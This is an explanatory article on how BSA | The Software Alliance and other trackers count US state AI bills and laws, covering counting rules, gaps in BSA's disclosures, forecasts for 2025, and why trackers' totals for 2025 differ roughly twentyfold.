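# BSA | The Software Alliance's Counts of US State AI Bills

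## What BSA is and how it counts state AI bills

BSA, the Business Software Alliance (also written as BSA | The Software Alliance), is a trade association of companies that make software for businesses. Since 2023 it has published counts of the AI-related bills that lawmakers introduce in US state legislatures. It counted 191 for 2023 and 693 for 2024. Several organizations keep such counts, and each uses its own criteria to decide which bills concern artificial intelligence.

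BSA compiles its figures while lobbying state governments on technology policy. To interpret them, readers need some knowledge of how state legislatures handle bills, because one proposal can be counted several times. They also need some knowledge of BSA's method, which BSA has described only briefly.

### The association and its stake

BSA calls itself the global trade association of the enterprise software industry, meaning software sold to companies and public bodies. Axios' *BSA The Software Alliance's 2024 plans* (2024) names Microsoft and IBM among the companies it represents. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, joined in July 2024. *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member* (Chon, 2024) calls BSA a lobbying group and lists Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce, Zoom and the AI start-up Cohere as existing members. *BSA Predicts Steady Stream of State AI Legislation in 2025* (Jenkins, 2024) adds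 Workday, which sells software for managing staff. In November 2025, BSA (2025) announced five more global members, including the travel technology company Amadeus and the tax software company Avalara.

Some of these companies build AI models, and others put AI into products they sell to employers, banks or government offices. State AI laws could set duties for both. A state law on AI in hiring, for instance, would matter a good deal to Workday. Its vice president for public policy, Chandler Morse, described the company's approach to state bills in Axios' *States fill the AI legislation void left by Congress* (2023): "There isn't a bill we don't red line." Red-lining a bill means marking up the draft with proposed changes.

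BSA runs a state advocacy program covering all 50 states. Heather Curry, who leads it, wrote BSA's *2024 State Summary on AI* (2024), the longer account that accompanied the 693 figure. Matthew Lenz, the senior director for state advocacy in 2023, told Bordelon (2023), in *BSA Pushes for State AI Efforts*, that the legislators most eager to draft AI bills were usually people with whom BSA already had good working relationships. One of them was James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who had organized a network of around 60 state legislators interested in AI. BSA therefore knows many of the people who write the bills it counts and has views on what those bills should contain.

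BSA counts AI bills as part of a larger effort to track state legislation. In its *2023 State Legislation Review*, BSA reported following more than 1,850 new bills that year in the 50 states and Washington, DC, on subjects that included privacy, government procurement, cybersecurity, the right to repair and automatically renewing contracts. The 191 AI-related bills come to about a tenth of that (191 ÷ 1,850 = 10.3%). A lobbying office has good reason to track bills broadly, since missing one that matters is worse than reading one that doesn't, but a list built this way is less obviously suited to measuring regulation.

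### From introduction to enactment

A legislator introduces a bill by formally filing it. The leadership then assigns it to a committee, which may hold hearings and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. If that chamber passes the bill, it goes to the other chamber, and if both pass it, it goes to the governor. A bill is enacted when it becomes law, usually with the governor's signature. In most states, a bill also becomes law if the governor does nothing.

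State lawmakers introduce hundreds of thousands of bills a year, and the vast majority never become law, according to *2026 Legislative Session Dates*, a guide from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients. Many never get a proper hearing. Most failed bills stall in committee until the session ends, without being voted down. A count of introductions therefore measures what legislators proposed and gives a bill that nobody took up the same weight as one that passed.

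Legislators often file companion bills, which put the same text before both chambers at once so that each can start work without waiting for the other. The *Glossary of Legislative Terms* from Virginia's Legislative Information System defines companions as a pair of identical bills, one in each chamber. The Texas Legislative Council's *Companions Screen* also includes bills that are only very similar. Texas's database has a separate label, "duplicate," for identical bills within a single chamber. Because these definitions differ, anyone merging companion bills in a count would have to decide how similar two texts must be.

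Some AI proposals also have two bill numbers. LexisNexis' *Common Themes Emerge in State AI Legislation* describes two such proposals from 2024: Hawaii's HB 2176 and SB 2572, on a state body to study and regulate AI, and New York's AB 8129 and SB 8209, on an AI bill of rights.

### Sessions and carried-over bills

About half of the states run two-year sessions, nearly all of which start in an odd-numbered year. In many of these states, a bill that has not passed by the end of the first year carries over to the second. MultiState's *2027 Legislative Session Dates* reports that 23 states carry bills over. In the other 27, a legislator who wants to try again has to reintroduce the bill, and it gets a new number.

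The legislatures of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold no regular session in even-numbered years. The other 46 meet every year, but Andrews noted in a 2017 primer for the National Conference of State Legislatures that seven states restrict the second year of the cycle to particular subjects, most often the budget.

Legislative calendars affect any comparison of 2023 with 2024. All 50 legislatures were due to meet in 2023 but only 46 in 2024, which would lower the 2024 total. However, 2024 was the second year of most two-year sessions, so it began with leftover bills, which 2023 had few of. These would raise the 2024 total if the tracker counts them in that year.

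A hypothetical case shows how much the counting rules can matter. In a state with a two-year session, a senator files a bill in 2023 to require labels on AI-made political advertisements, and a colleague files the identical text in the lower chamber. Neither bill passes that year, and both carry over into 2024.

| Counting rule | 2023 | 2024 | Two-year sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companions count once; new bills only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
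| Every bill counts; new bills only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Companions count once; carried-over bills included | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Every bill counts; carried-over bills included | 2 | 2 | 4 |

One idea can produce from one to four entries depending on the counting rule, and none of the four rules is a mistake. If the state did not allow carry-over and the two legislators filed again in 2024, even a count of only new bills would reach four. The choice of rule also affects the share of bills enacted. Suppose the governor signs the senator's version in 2024. A tracker that includes carried-over bills would record one law from one bill (100%) if it merged companions, or one law from two bills (50%) if it counted every bill separately.

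### What BSA discloses

BSA gave its fullest description of what it includes in its first press release on the subject, of September 27, 2023. There BSA (2023) explained that its figure for bill introductions covered legislation on:

- specific uses of AI
- frameworks for governing AI
- inventories of the AI that states themselves use
- task forces and committees
- law enforcement's use of AI tools
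- state governments' use of AI

The count therefore includes almost any bill that touches on AI. A bill to create a study committee counts the same as a bill to regulate private companies.

The list may be incomplete, since BSA wrote only that the figure "includes" these subjects. It omits deepfakes (realistic fake audio, images or video of a person, made with AI), although the same release reports on deepfake bills and Axios, using BSA's analysis, called them the most popular theme of the year. BSA presumably counts them under specific uses. Its *2023 State Legislation Review* puts artificial intelligence and "automated decision making" in one category, so a bill on decisions by software might qualify without mentioning AI.

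In February 2024 BSA published a running count of 407 AI-related bills and gave more detail about it than about either annual total. BSA (2024) said that the count closed on February 7, included bills carried over from 2023, and used the same method as in September 2023.

BSA gave the 693 figure in a press release, *2025 State AI Wave Building After 700 Bills in 2024* (2024), on October 22, 2024. According to the release, BSA drew on its own tracking and on unnamed third-party platforms, which are databases that let subscribers search bills across the states. Lawmakers in 45 states introduced AI-related bills, four legislatures were not in session, and Arkansas had no such bills. The release sorts the bills into four broad groups: high-risk uses of AI (decisions with serious effects on people, such as hiring or lending), digital replicas of people, deepfakes, and government use. These groups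 do not match the 2023 list, and they describe what BSA found more than what it was looking for.

### What BSA leaves out

Neither the press releases nor the longer 2024 summary lists the bills. This is the most serious gap, because a list would let an outsider work out most of the other missing information. Without one, outsiders can't check whether a given bill is in the total, remove duplicates, or separate bills that would bind companies from those that would fund a study.

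BSA has not given its search terms either, and they matter because people use the label "AI" loosely. StateScoop's *AI discourse hasn't totally eclipsed data-privacy efforts, as some had worried*, an October 2025 look back at that year's bills, paraphrases Craig Albright, BSA's senior vice president for US government relations, as saying that AI legislation could be anything that includes the term "AI." Albright was describing the field at large and did not offer this as BSA's own test. BSA's test could be narrower, if its staff read each bill and discard passing mentions, or broader, if they keep bills on automated decisions that never use the term.

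BSA does not say how it counts companion bills, which are versions of the same proposal introduced in both chambers. New York led the February 2024 count with 65 bills, but these could represent considerably fewer proposals. The state's AI bill of rights, for example, had a version in each chamber. BSA also does not specify which kinds of documents it counts. The 2024 summary refers to 693 "pieces of legislation", while the press release calls them bills, so it is unclear whether the total includes formal resolutions. The 2023 release covers the District of Columbia, while the 2024 material mentions only states.

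BSA disclosed a rule for carried-over bills in its February count but did not mention the subject afterward. Lawmakers introduced 211 of that count's 407 bills in January 2024, which is 52%, though BSA called it "nearly half." The other 196 came from the first week of February or from 2023. BSA put January's pace at about 50 bills a week. If that pace held into February, around 150 of the 407 bills were carried over from 2023.

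BSA compared the 407 bills in its February count with the 67 introduced by the same date in 2023 and reported a 6.1-fold increase (407 ÷ 67 = 6.1). But the 407 include an estimated 150 older bills that carried over, and few bills can have carried over into 2023, when most two-year sessions were just starting. Without the older bills, the increase is about 3.8-fold (257 ÷ 67).

It is unclear whether the annual total of 693 includes carried-over bills. BSA wrote that lawmakers "introduced" almost 700 bills in 2024, which suggests only new bills, but it had used the same verb for the 407, which included carried-over bills. If the February rule still applied in October, about 150 of the 693 would be bills from 2023, and many of those would also be among the 191. The ambiguity misled at least one reader, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Measures Expected at Forefront for State Legislatures in 2025* (2024)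 reported the 407 in mid-October 2024 as bills introduced "this year."

Tracking platforms can add to the confusion through how they treat dates. BillTrack50's *How Legislative Sessions Work* explains that a search on its platform for either year of a two-year session returns every bill from the whole session. A search for 2024 would also return California's 2023 bills, which the user would have to remove by sorting by date. The platform assigns bills filed in December for a session starting in January to the later year. BSA has not said whether it uses this platform or corrects for these date rules.

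BSA first gave the figure of 191 in a summary dated September 22, 2023, and Axios reported it as the number "so far." Thirteen months later, BSA published the same 191 as its total for 2023. Some legislatures sit until the end of December, so it seems unlikely that nobody filed an AI bill after late September. BSA probably never updated the number. The 693 figure dates from October 2024, so it was also published before the year ended. Both figures are best read as counts up to early autumn, though BSA has not specified the exact cutoff dates.

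BSA does not appear to have filled any of these gaps since, or to have published an annual summary for 2025. When StateScoop looked back in October 2025 at the wave of bills BSA had predicted a year earlier, it interviewed Albright about the prediction but took its bill totals from another tracker.

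## What BSA counted in 2023 and 2024, and what it forecast for 2025

BSA has published three counts of state AI bills: 191 in September 2023, 407 in February 2024 and 693 in October 2024. With the last count, it forecast a "wave" of state AI legislation in 2025. BSA's accompanying figures on bill topics and laws passed show that deepfake bills accounted for at least half of the growth in 2024 and probably most of the AI laws passed that year.

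### September 2023: 191 bills

In 2023, BSA counted 191 bills in 31 states, about six per state, and announced an increase of 440% over 2022. It did not publish the 2022 count, but a 440% increase makes the new count 5.4 times the old one, so the 2022 count was about 35 (191 ÷ 5.4 = 35.4). BSA's review of the year gave the increase as "more than 400%", which is consistent with this estimate because it implies a 2022 count below about 38 (191 ÷ 5 = 38.2).

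With a base of only 35 bills, every 35 extra bills add 100 percentage points to the increase. If BSA's staff had missed ten bills in 2022, the true base would be 45 and the increase 324%. The base was also a little low because four legislatures held no regular session in 2022. Lawmakers still introduced some 156 more AI bills in 2023 than in 2022, which is a real change, but the 440% figure reflects the small number of bills in 2022 as much as the growth in 2023. BSA also said that 2023 brought more bills than the previous two years combined. That is a much weaker claim, because with 35 bills in 2022, it would be true even if lawmakers had introduced 150 in 2021.

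Deepfake bills grew far more slowly than other AI bills in 2023. BSA reported a 50% rise in them, and Axios gave their number as 37, which implies about 25 in 2022 (37 ÷ 1.5 = 24.7). If BSA's AI totals for both years included deepfake bills, about 25 of the 35 bills in 2022 were about deepfakes, and bills on other subjects rose from about 10 to 154. Nearly all of the growth in 2023 would then have come from those other subjects, such as governance frameworks, inventories of the AI that states use, and task forces.

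BSA counted 14 of the 191 bills (7.3%) as having become law and reported that 15%, or about 29, had passed at least one chamber. Roughly half of the bills that passed a first chamber therefore became law. The law firm Akin's summary, *BSA The Software Alliance Released State AI Legislation Summary* (2023), says the laws came from nine states. Digital Watch's *US state legislatures take the lead in AI regulation surge in 2023* (2023) lists them as Connecticut, Florida, Illinois, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, Texas, Virginia and Washington. According to BSA's review, most of the laws concerned deepfakes, government use of AI or study bodies. Of the 37 deepfake bills, 6 were enacted (16%), compared with 8 of the other 154 bills (5%).

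California is not among the nine states, although Axios described its legislators as among the most prolific drafters of AI bills. A likely reason is that California's governor signs or vetoes many of the year's bills in September and October, and BSA dated its summary September 22. BSA later reused this figure as its total for 2023, so growth rates based on it may be too high. For example, if late filings had brought the 2023 total to 210 bills, 693 would be 3.3 times that total instead of 3.6 times.

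### February 2024: 407 bills

On February 7, 2024, BSA listed 407 state AI bills, six times as many as a year earlier, partly because the list included bills carried over from 2023. BSA classed 192 of them (47%) as deepfake bills, more than five times as many as it had counted by September 2023. Of the 211 bills that lawmakers introduced in January 2024, 101 concerned deepfakes.

BSA first gave this count to Axios, which reported election-related AI bills in 33 states in *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week*. Matthew Lenz of BSA told Axios, "A lot of the deepfake language is similar across states." The total rises each time another state introduces a bill with the same text.

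Five states accounted for 174 of the 407 bills on the list (43%): New York with 65, California with 29, Tennessee with 28, Illinois with 27 and New Jersey with 25. Axios attributed Tennessee's high rank to its music industry, which wanted protection against AI imitations of artists.

The number of states with AI bills is slightly uncertain. BSA said the bills came from 41 states, but also said in the same release that only 40 of the 41 states in session had one. Axios named two states in session without an AI bill, Alabama and Wyoming.

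Axios' headline figure of 50 bills a week was accurate for January, but the pace did not last. In the 37 weeks from February 7 to the release of BSA's next count on October 22, its total rose by 286, or about 8 bills a week. If the October total excludes the estimated 150 carried-over bills, the pace was about 12 a week ((693 − 257) ÷ 37). Most legislatures convene in January and many set early filing deadlines, so January's rate is a poor guide to the rest of the year.

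The total also became outdated. A week before BSA published its figure of 693 bills for 2024, Bloomberg Law was still reporting "at least 407." The statement was true because it said "at least," but a reader who took 407 as the year's total would have missed 286 bills, or 41% of BSA's eventual count. Bloomberg Law also compared the 407 with the 191 for 2023, which suggests that the number of bills had roughly doubled, while BSA's later figures show that it had more than tripled.

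BSA did not say whether the 693 bills it counted for 2024 include bills carried over from 2023. The snapshot weakly suggests that they do not. In 2023, lawmakers had introduced 35% of the year's bills by February 7 (67 ÷ 191). The comparable share for 2024 is 37% (257 ÷ 693) if all 693 bills were new, and 47% (257 ÷ 543) if about 150 were carried over. The 37% figure is closer to the 2023 share, but the comparison covers only two years, and their legislative calendars differed.

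### October 2024: 693 bills

The October total of 693 bills was 3.6 times the 2023 total of 191. Some of the increase came from new states, as the list grew from 31 to 45, but most came from a rise in the average number of bills per state, from 6.2 to 15.4.

The number of laws grew even faster, from 14 to 113. Those 113 laws were 16.3% of the 693 bills, though BSA's press release put the share at "just under 20 percent". Another 77 bills passed only one chamber, so 190 bills, or 27%, got through at least one, compared with 15% in 2023. The later closing date explains some of the difference, since BSA noted that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had approved a significant number of AI bills by the time it published.

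BSA's summary gives these figures for its four main topics:

| Topic | States | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 43 | over 300 | 71 |
| Government use of AI | 19 | over 40 | not given |
| Digital replicas | 7 | nearly 20 | 3 |
| High-risk AI | 12 | not given | 1 |

Tennessee, Illinois and California enacted the three laws on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. Colorado enacted the one on high-risk AI, the first comprehensive state law on the subject. Legislators in 11 other states considered similar bills.

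The table covers only about half of the total. Bills on deepfakes, government use and digital replicas add up to roughly 360, which leaves about 330. High-risk bills in a dozen states are unlikely to account for many of those. Some of the rest presumably set up study groups, since BSA reported that 33 states created task forces or told existing committees to look into AI. Others fell outside the four topics, including a California law that requires developers of generative AI to document their training data. BSA did not break down the remainder.

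Deepfake laws made up 63% of the AI laws BSA counted in 2024 (71 of 113), assuming the 71 are part of the 113. BSA does not state this outright, but the assumption seems safe because BSA presents deepfakes as one of the groups into which the year's bills fell. The figure of 71 is also plausible. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025), which uses a separate tracker, puts the number of deepfake laws at 52 by July 10, 2024, more than three months before BSA published its count.

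Separating deepfakes from everything else changes the picture of growth:

| | 2023 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake bills | 37 | over 300 | more than 8 times |
| Other AI bills | 154 | under 393 | less than 2.6 times |
| Deepfake laws | 6 | 71 | 11.8 times |
| Other AI laws | 8 | 42 | 5.3 times |

At least 263 of the 502 additional bills concerned deepfakes, as did 65 of the 99 additional laws. In 2023, by contrast, other subjects accounted for most of the increase. According to BSA, the deepfake bills limit fakes in election messages and set civil or criminal penalties for fakes made to harass or defame someone. Such laws apply mainly to people who make or spread fakes and have little bearing on how an employer or a bank uses software.

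Craig Albright said in Pluribus News' *AI bills poised to boom again in ’25* (2024) that BSA had focused most on bills against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. Only one of the 113 laws came from that category.

### The forecast for 2025

BSA had made a successful forecast before, telling Axios in September 2023 that it expected a wave of proposals to become law in 2024, with Connecticut at the center. The number of laws then rose eightfold. Connecticut's high-risk bill narrowly failed, but Colorado enacted one that BSA said largely mirrored it.

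BSA made two predictions for 2025, one of which was about volume. In its summary, it expected state policymakers to introduce "hundreds more" proposals, and Albright told Pluribus News that "the wave would continue to build." Miller (2024), in *BSA Says More AI Legislative Proposals Coming From US States*, quotes him as saying that "2025 has already started." BSA gave no specific figure. After a year with 693 bills, its prediction was almost certain to come true, unless "hundreds more" meant hundreds more than in 2024.

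BSA's other prediction, about what the bills would contain, was riskier. It expected legislators to bring back high-risk bills like Colorado's and named Connecticut, Texas and California as the states to watch. It also compared AI with two earlier subjects on which states had acted while Congress did not. All 50 states passed laws on notifying people of data breaches between 2002 and 2018, and 20 states passed comprehensive privacy laws between 2018 and 2024. The comparison suggested that Colorado's law would be the first of many, although the earlier laws spread over several years and BSA did not claim that AI laws would spread in a single session. Debevoise's *The Federal AI Moratorium is DOA; What’s Next for State AI Regulation?* (2025), a law firm's survey, reports that in late 2024 many observers also predicted a rapid spread of broad AI acts across the states.

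BSA appears to have published no total for 2025 or 2026, so its own counts cannot be used to check its prediction about volume. Albright's January 2026 post on state and federal AI law, BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (2026), discusses recent state laws but gives no bill count. Based on other trackers' counts, introductions almost certainly rose. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), for instance, gives 1,136 bills for 2025 and 635 for 2024. Readers can easily mistake these totals for BSA's. StateScoop's October 2025 article gave a figure of 1,080 bills for the year immediately after BSA's prediction, and that figure matches the one in MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025).

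The prediction about high-risk laws already looked doubtful by May 2025, when Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles* reviewed the bills. Virginia's governor had vetoed that state's bill, and bills in Georgia, Iowa, Maryland and New Mexico had failed. In two of the three states that BSA had named, sponsors had scaled back their own bills. Representative Giovanni Capriglione of Texas had overhauled his after objections from business groups and free-market advocates, and Senator James Maroney of Connecticut had removed the provisions on algorithmic discrimination from his. California was still considering such bills.

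Albright told Pluribus News that the volume of bills had increased but that the politics and economics of AI regulation had changed. He said the 2024 election had emboldened opponents of regulation and that officials worried moving too fast would hurt their states economically. Maroney likewise saw venture capital investors influencing the states through the Trump administration.

In October, Albright told StateScoop that a year earlier BSA would have expected states to pass these laws, but "that didn't happen in the way that it looked like it might." On high-risk AI, he had seen "less action on those bills than we were expecting a year ago." He still regarded the rise in introductions as proof that BSA had accurately forecast a wave of bills. The forecast was right about introductions, but those were easier to predict than whether the bills would pass.

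BSA's website also emphasized the number of bills. Pluribus News had run the May article under a headline about mounting hurdles, but BSA reposted part of it as *Increased Wave in State AI Legislation* (Jenkins, 2025). BSA titled its post of the October interview *BSA SVP US Government Relations Craig Albright Highlights 2025 AI Bill Surge* (Quinlan, 2025).

Albright's verdict on the laws matches outside assessments. Debevoise found in July 2025 that every comprehensive state bill other than Colorado's had stalled, been vetoed or been narrowed dramatically. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a review for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also describes a move from sweeping frameworks to narrower bills. MultiState's count of enacted AI laws still rose from 99 to 136, but states fell short on the kind of law that BSA had expected.

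BSA also did not foresee that states would act on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Albright told StateScoop that bills on the transparency of these models had made more progress in 2025 than in 2024. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires safety assessments, public safety documentation and incident reports for such models, and New York passed a similar act. BSA had sorted the 2024 bills into four topics that did not include frontier models, although its summary mentioned Newsom's veto of SB 1047, an earlier California bill on large models.

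Engine, a nonprofit that represents start-ups, reported in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that the number of state AI bills introduced had risen again, and that legislators had moved further from broad frameworks toward rules for particular products and uses. In May 2026, Colorado legislators introduced a bill to replace the state's broad AI law, which no other state had yet used as a model. BSA responded with a statement titled *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026).

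## How other trackers count the same bills

Several other organizations count state AI bills, and their totals for 2025 range from 56 to 1,208. The high totals include almost any bill that touches on AI, as BSA's count does. Most of the low totals include only bills of a particular kind, usually those that could bind private companies.

### Wide counts

MultiState's count is the closest match to BSA's. For 2024, MultiState found 635 bills and 99 laws, while BSA found 693 and 113, and both found bills in 45 states. BSA's counts are 9% higher for bills and 14% higher for laws, but the share of bills enacted is similar, at 15.6% for MultiState and 16.3% for BSA. Because BSA has never published a list of its bills, this similarity is the best available evidence that its total is about right. It doesn't show that the two counted the same bills. It also doesn't settle whether BSA's 693 includes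 carried-over bills, because MultiState's figure is about midway between 693 and the roughly 543 that would remain without them.

MultiState tracks bills for hundreds of clients with different interests, and its public total combines everything those clients regard as AI policy. Its tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, lists bills on generative AI, study task forces, budget items for AI investment or education, and the "right to compute," meaning protection for access to computing power. The total also includes bills on facial recognition and autonomous vehicles, so a bill to allow tests of driverless cars counts as AI-related.

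MultiState merges New York's companion bills in its list of laws but counts them separately in its total of introduced bills. A New York proposal that is filed in both chambers and then signed therefore counts as two bills and one law, which makes MultiState's enactment rates slightly too low.

Counts also depend on the date they were taken. On November 21, 2025, with seven states still in session, MultiState had counted 1,136 bills and 136 laws for the year. It gave the share enacted as 10%, though 136 of 1,136 is 12%. Its year-end review, *2025 State of State AI Policy*, raised the totals to 1,208 bills and 144 laws, and its tracker page lists 145 laws. Two of the 2025 laws are Virginia bills signed in 2024, which MultiState included because that state's two-year session ended in 2025.

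The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators and their staff, also counts bills broadly. In the supplement to their review for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), Gluck and colleagues put NCSL's 2025 list at 1,033 bills that October. NCSL's topic labels include studies, appropriations, education, and the use of AI by courts and private companies. Its list covers Washington, DC, and some US territories as well as the states.

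Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab compiles its database mainly from LegiScan, a service that collects state legislative records. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), an article for the Consumer Federation of America, reported that as of August 11 the database held 1,065 bills active in 2025, of which 219 had become law. It said the other 846 had stalled, failed or been vetoed. A few of those could still have passed, because some legislatures were in session in August.

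Vanderbilt's total for bills is close to the others, but it counted 219 laws by August, while MultiState counted 136 by November. Merged companion bills in New York cannot account for a gap of 83. A more likely reason is that Vanderbilt's database, which Winters and Weiland describe as including everything, picks up budgets and other routine measures that mention AI and usually pass.

In its *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data (CAID) separates "core" bills, in which AI is the main subject, from "adjacent" bills, in which AI is a tool within some other area of policy. The tracker lists 657 core bills for 2025.

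CAID counted 64 core bills in 2022 and 328 in 2023, against an estimated 35 and 191 for BSA. CAID's totals are much higher even though its core category excludes bills that a broader count would include. CAID also covers DC and the territories, and BSA apparently stopped its 2023 count in September, but these differences seem too small to explain the whole gap, so BSA probably missed many bills in both years. CAID's figures support BSA's growth rate better than its totals, since CAID's count rose 5.1-fold (328 ÷ 64) and BSA's 5.4-fold.

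### Filtered counts

In their main report, Gluck and colleagues counted 210 bills in 42 states that could directly or indirectly affect how private companies develop or use AI. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing and bills that update criminal law. They also left out all bills on subjects where legislation seldom creates duties for AI companies, including elections, housing, agriculture and public education. They kept bills on government use of AI that were likely to impose requirements on vendors. For example, a rule that agencies may buy only audited software would also affect the seller.

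FPF's figure of 20 enacted bills (9.5% of 210) includes nine that had passed both chambers but were still waiting for a governor's decision. MultiState's later lists show that six of those nine became law. California's governor vetoed at least one, the LEAD for Kids Act, as Engine notes. The final number is therefore between 17 and 19.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a professional body for privacy and AI governance, has the strictest test, counting only bills that apply to the private sector and across industries. IAPP acknowledges that this leaves out many bills with real effects, such as those on AI in hiring or in state agencies. Winters and Weiland found 56 bills in the tracker's July 2025 update, 6 of which had passed. The six may not all have been law, since Virginia's governor had vetoed one cross-industry bill that both chambers passed, and New York's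 governor had yet to act on another.

Even IAPP's total mixes new duties with voluntary measures. Some bills offer companies protection from liability if they voluntarily adopt a risk management program, and IAPP's tracker displays these measures the same way as mandatory ones.

The Brookings Institution, a think tank, has a total similar to FPF's, but the reasons for its size are less clear. In *How different states are approaching AI*, Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025) used Brookings data up to June 27, 2025, covering 260 measures, of which 22 had passed. They gave no rule for inclusion, noting only that trackers use different criteria. The data include the subjects that FPF excludes. The largest theme, with 53 bills, was sexual images made without consent or showing children, and another 33 bills dealt with elections.

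Brookings probably missed many bills and laws, so its figures are best treated as a partial list. Most sessions end by July, so the early closing date cannot explain why Brookings had less than a quarter of MultiState's total. Brookings also recorded no laws on sexual images or elections, while MultiState counted 65 deepfake laws by November of that year. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 121 AI laws by July 1, 2025, four days after the Brookings data closed.

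### Why the 2025 totals differ twentyfold

| Tracker | Bills included | Count as of | Bills | Laws | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Any AI policy, including driverless cars and facial recognition | End of 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| Vanderbilt | Any bill on AI active in 2025 | August 11 | 1,065 | 219 | 20.6% |
| NCSL | Any bill under its AI topics | October | 1,033 | not given | – |
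| CAID | AI is the main subject | not given | 657 | not given | – |
| Brookings | No rule stated | June 27 | 260 | 22 | 8.5% |
| FPF | Could affect private companies | September | 210 | 20, including 9 unsigned | 9.5% |
| IAPP | Private sector, across industries | July | 56 | 6 passed | 10.7% |

The largest total is about 22 times the smallest (1,208 ÷ 56 = 21.6). Differences in closing date explain very little of this gap. Vanderbilt's August total is 19 times IAPP's July total, and MultiState's count grew by only 6% after November 21.

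Nearly all of the spread comes from two decisions about scope. The first is whether to count bills that place no duty on companies. FPF's researchers sorted 980 bills from NCSL's list and found that 295 would place obligations on industry, a reduction by a factor of 3.3. The second is whether to count bills limited to one industry or use, such as health insurance or hiring. Going from those 295 bills to IAPP's 56 reduces the count by another factor of 5.3, for a combined factor of 17.5 (980 ÷ 56). This calculation is rough because it combines lists made by different organizations at different times.

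The totals therefore suit different questions. A wide count can show how much attention legislators are giving to AI and roughly how many bills a lobbying office has to read. MultiState presents its own total as a sign of policymakers' interest. FPF's count is more useful to a company that wants to know how many proposals might affect its products. IAPP's list comes closest to showing how many states are considering a general AI law like the one Colorado passed in 2024, and a wide count is almost no help with that question.

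### Which bills and laws bind companies

FPF's researchers sorted 980 bills from NCSL's list and classed 295 of them, or 30.1%, as placing obligations on industry. Their caption gives the size of the list as 1,033, which would lower the share to 28.6%. Either way, about seven in ten bills would have placed no such obligation.

Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that NCSL itself labeled 589 AI bills as private-sector in 2025, up from 86 in 2023. Neither they nor FPF's researchers discuss why the 2025 count is twice the other count of 295, but other published figures explain most of the difference.

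Part of the gap comes from timing. NCSL's *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025), a slide presentation from September 9, gives 475 bills under "private sector use," 114 fewer than the later count of 589. That 24% rise seems too large to come only from new bills so late in the year, so NCSL may also have added the label to older ones.

The remaining gap, between 475 and 295, arises because NCSL's private-sector label describes a bill's subject, and a bill can concern companies' use of AI without requiring them to do anything. NCSL also gives many bills more than one label, so the figures for the 17 topics on its slide add up to 2,223, about twice the number of bills on the list.

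FPF's researchers, by contrast, seem to have put each bill in a single category, with only 10.5% of the bills, a little over 100, under private-sector use. A bill on how health insurers use AI might carry both the health and the private-sector labels at NCSL but appear only under health in FPF's chart. Most of the 295 bills that would bind industry must therefore be in other categories. The better figure for how many bills would put a duty on companies is 295, since 589 is the number that concern business use of AI in some way.

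FPF's own list of 210 bills is an inexact guide to how many bills place obligations on industry. About 76% of those listed do, or roughly 160, but the same researchers found 295 such bills on NCSL's list. FPF excluded whole subjects such as housing and elections, which also removed bills in those areas that would bind companies.

How a tracker labels bills affects which subject appears most common. On NCSL's slide, private-sector use ranks first and government use second, with 251 bills. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, a preliminary review of more than 1,000 bills, ranks public-sector governance first, with 223 bills.

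MultiState has sorted laws instead of bills. It looks for mandates on developers, which build AI systems, or deployers, which use them in their business.

| Type of law | November 21, 2025 | Year-end |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 65 | 67 |
| Mandates only for the public sector | 19 | 22 |
| No mandate | 26 | 27 |
| Mandates for private developers or deployers | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 136 | 144 |

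About one law in five binds private developers or deployers (28 ÷ 144 = 19.4%), or one for about every 43 bills introduced (1,208 ÷ 28). The count of 28 is slightly low because MultiState categorizes a few laws that also bind companies under deepfakes. One of these, a Texas law, requires apps and websites that host sexual deepfakes to remove them within 72 hours of a reasonable request.

Most of the laws that bind companies are narrow. MultiState classed only 5 of the 26 in the November list as broad. They include California's SB 53 on frontier models and another California law that prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. The other 21 deal with particular products or trades. Nebraska and Texas, for instance, barred health insurers' reviewers from leaving certain coverage decisions entirely to an algorithm, and California required food delivery platforms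 to let customers reach a human.

Counting only the laws that matter to industry comes closest to showing how much regulation companies face, but it depends on judgment. FPF and MultiState both tried to do this, yet only 12 laws appear on both FPF's list of 20 and MultiState's list of 26. MultiState's list includes laws on pricing algorithms and health insurance reviews that FPF's omits. FPF's includes a Montana law on AI in critical infrastructure and a Connecticut privacy law with rules on automated decisions, which MultiState did not count as private-sector mandates.

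Trackers report different totals for laws even when they agree that a law is in force. For all of 2025, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, counted 73 AI laws in 27 states. MultiState counted 144, about twice as many. NYU's center counted 159 in 46 states and listed another 37 on data centers separately.

### Totals for 2026

The newest full total is NCSL's count of 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted (18.2%), quoted by Niparko (2026) in *AI Regulation in 2026*, a review published on November 25. In March, the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cited NCSL's tracker for a count of over 800 bills in 44 states and DC. Around June, Engine reported more than 1,500 bills in 45 states without naming a source.

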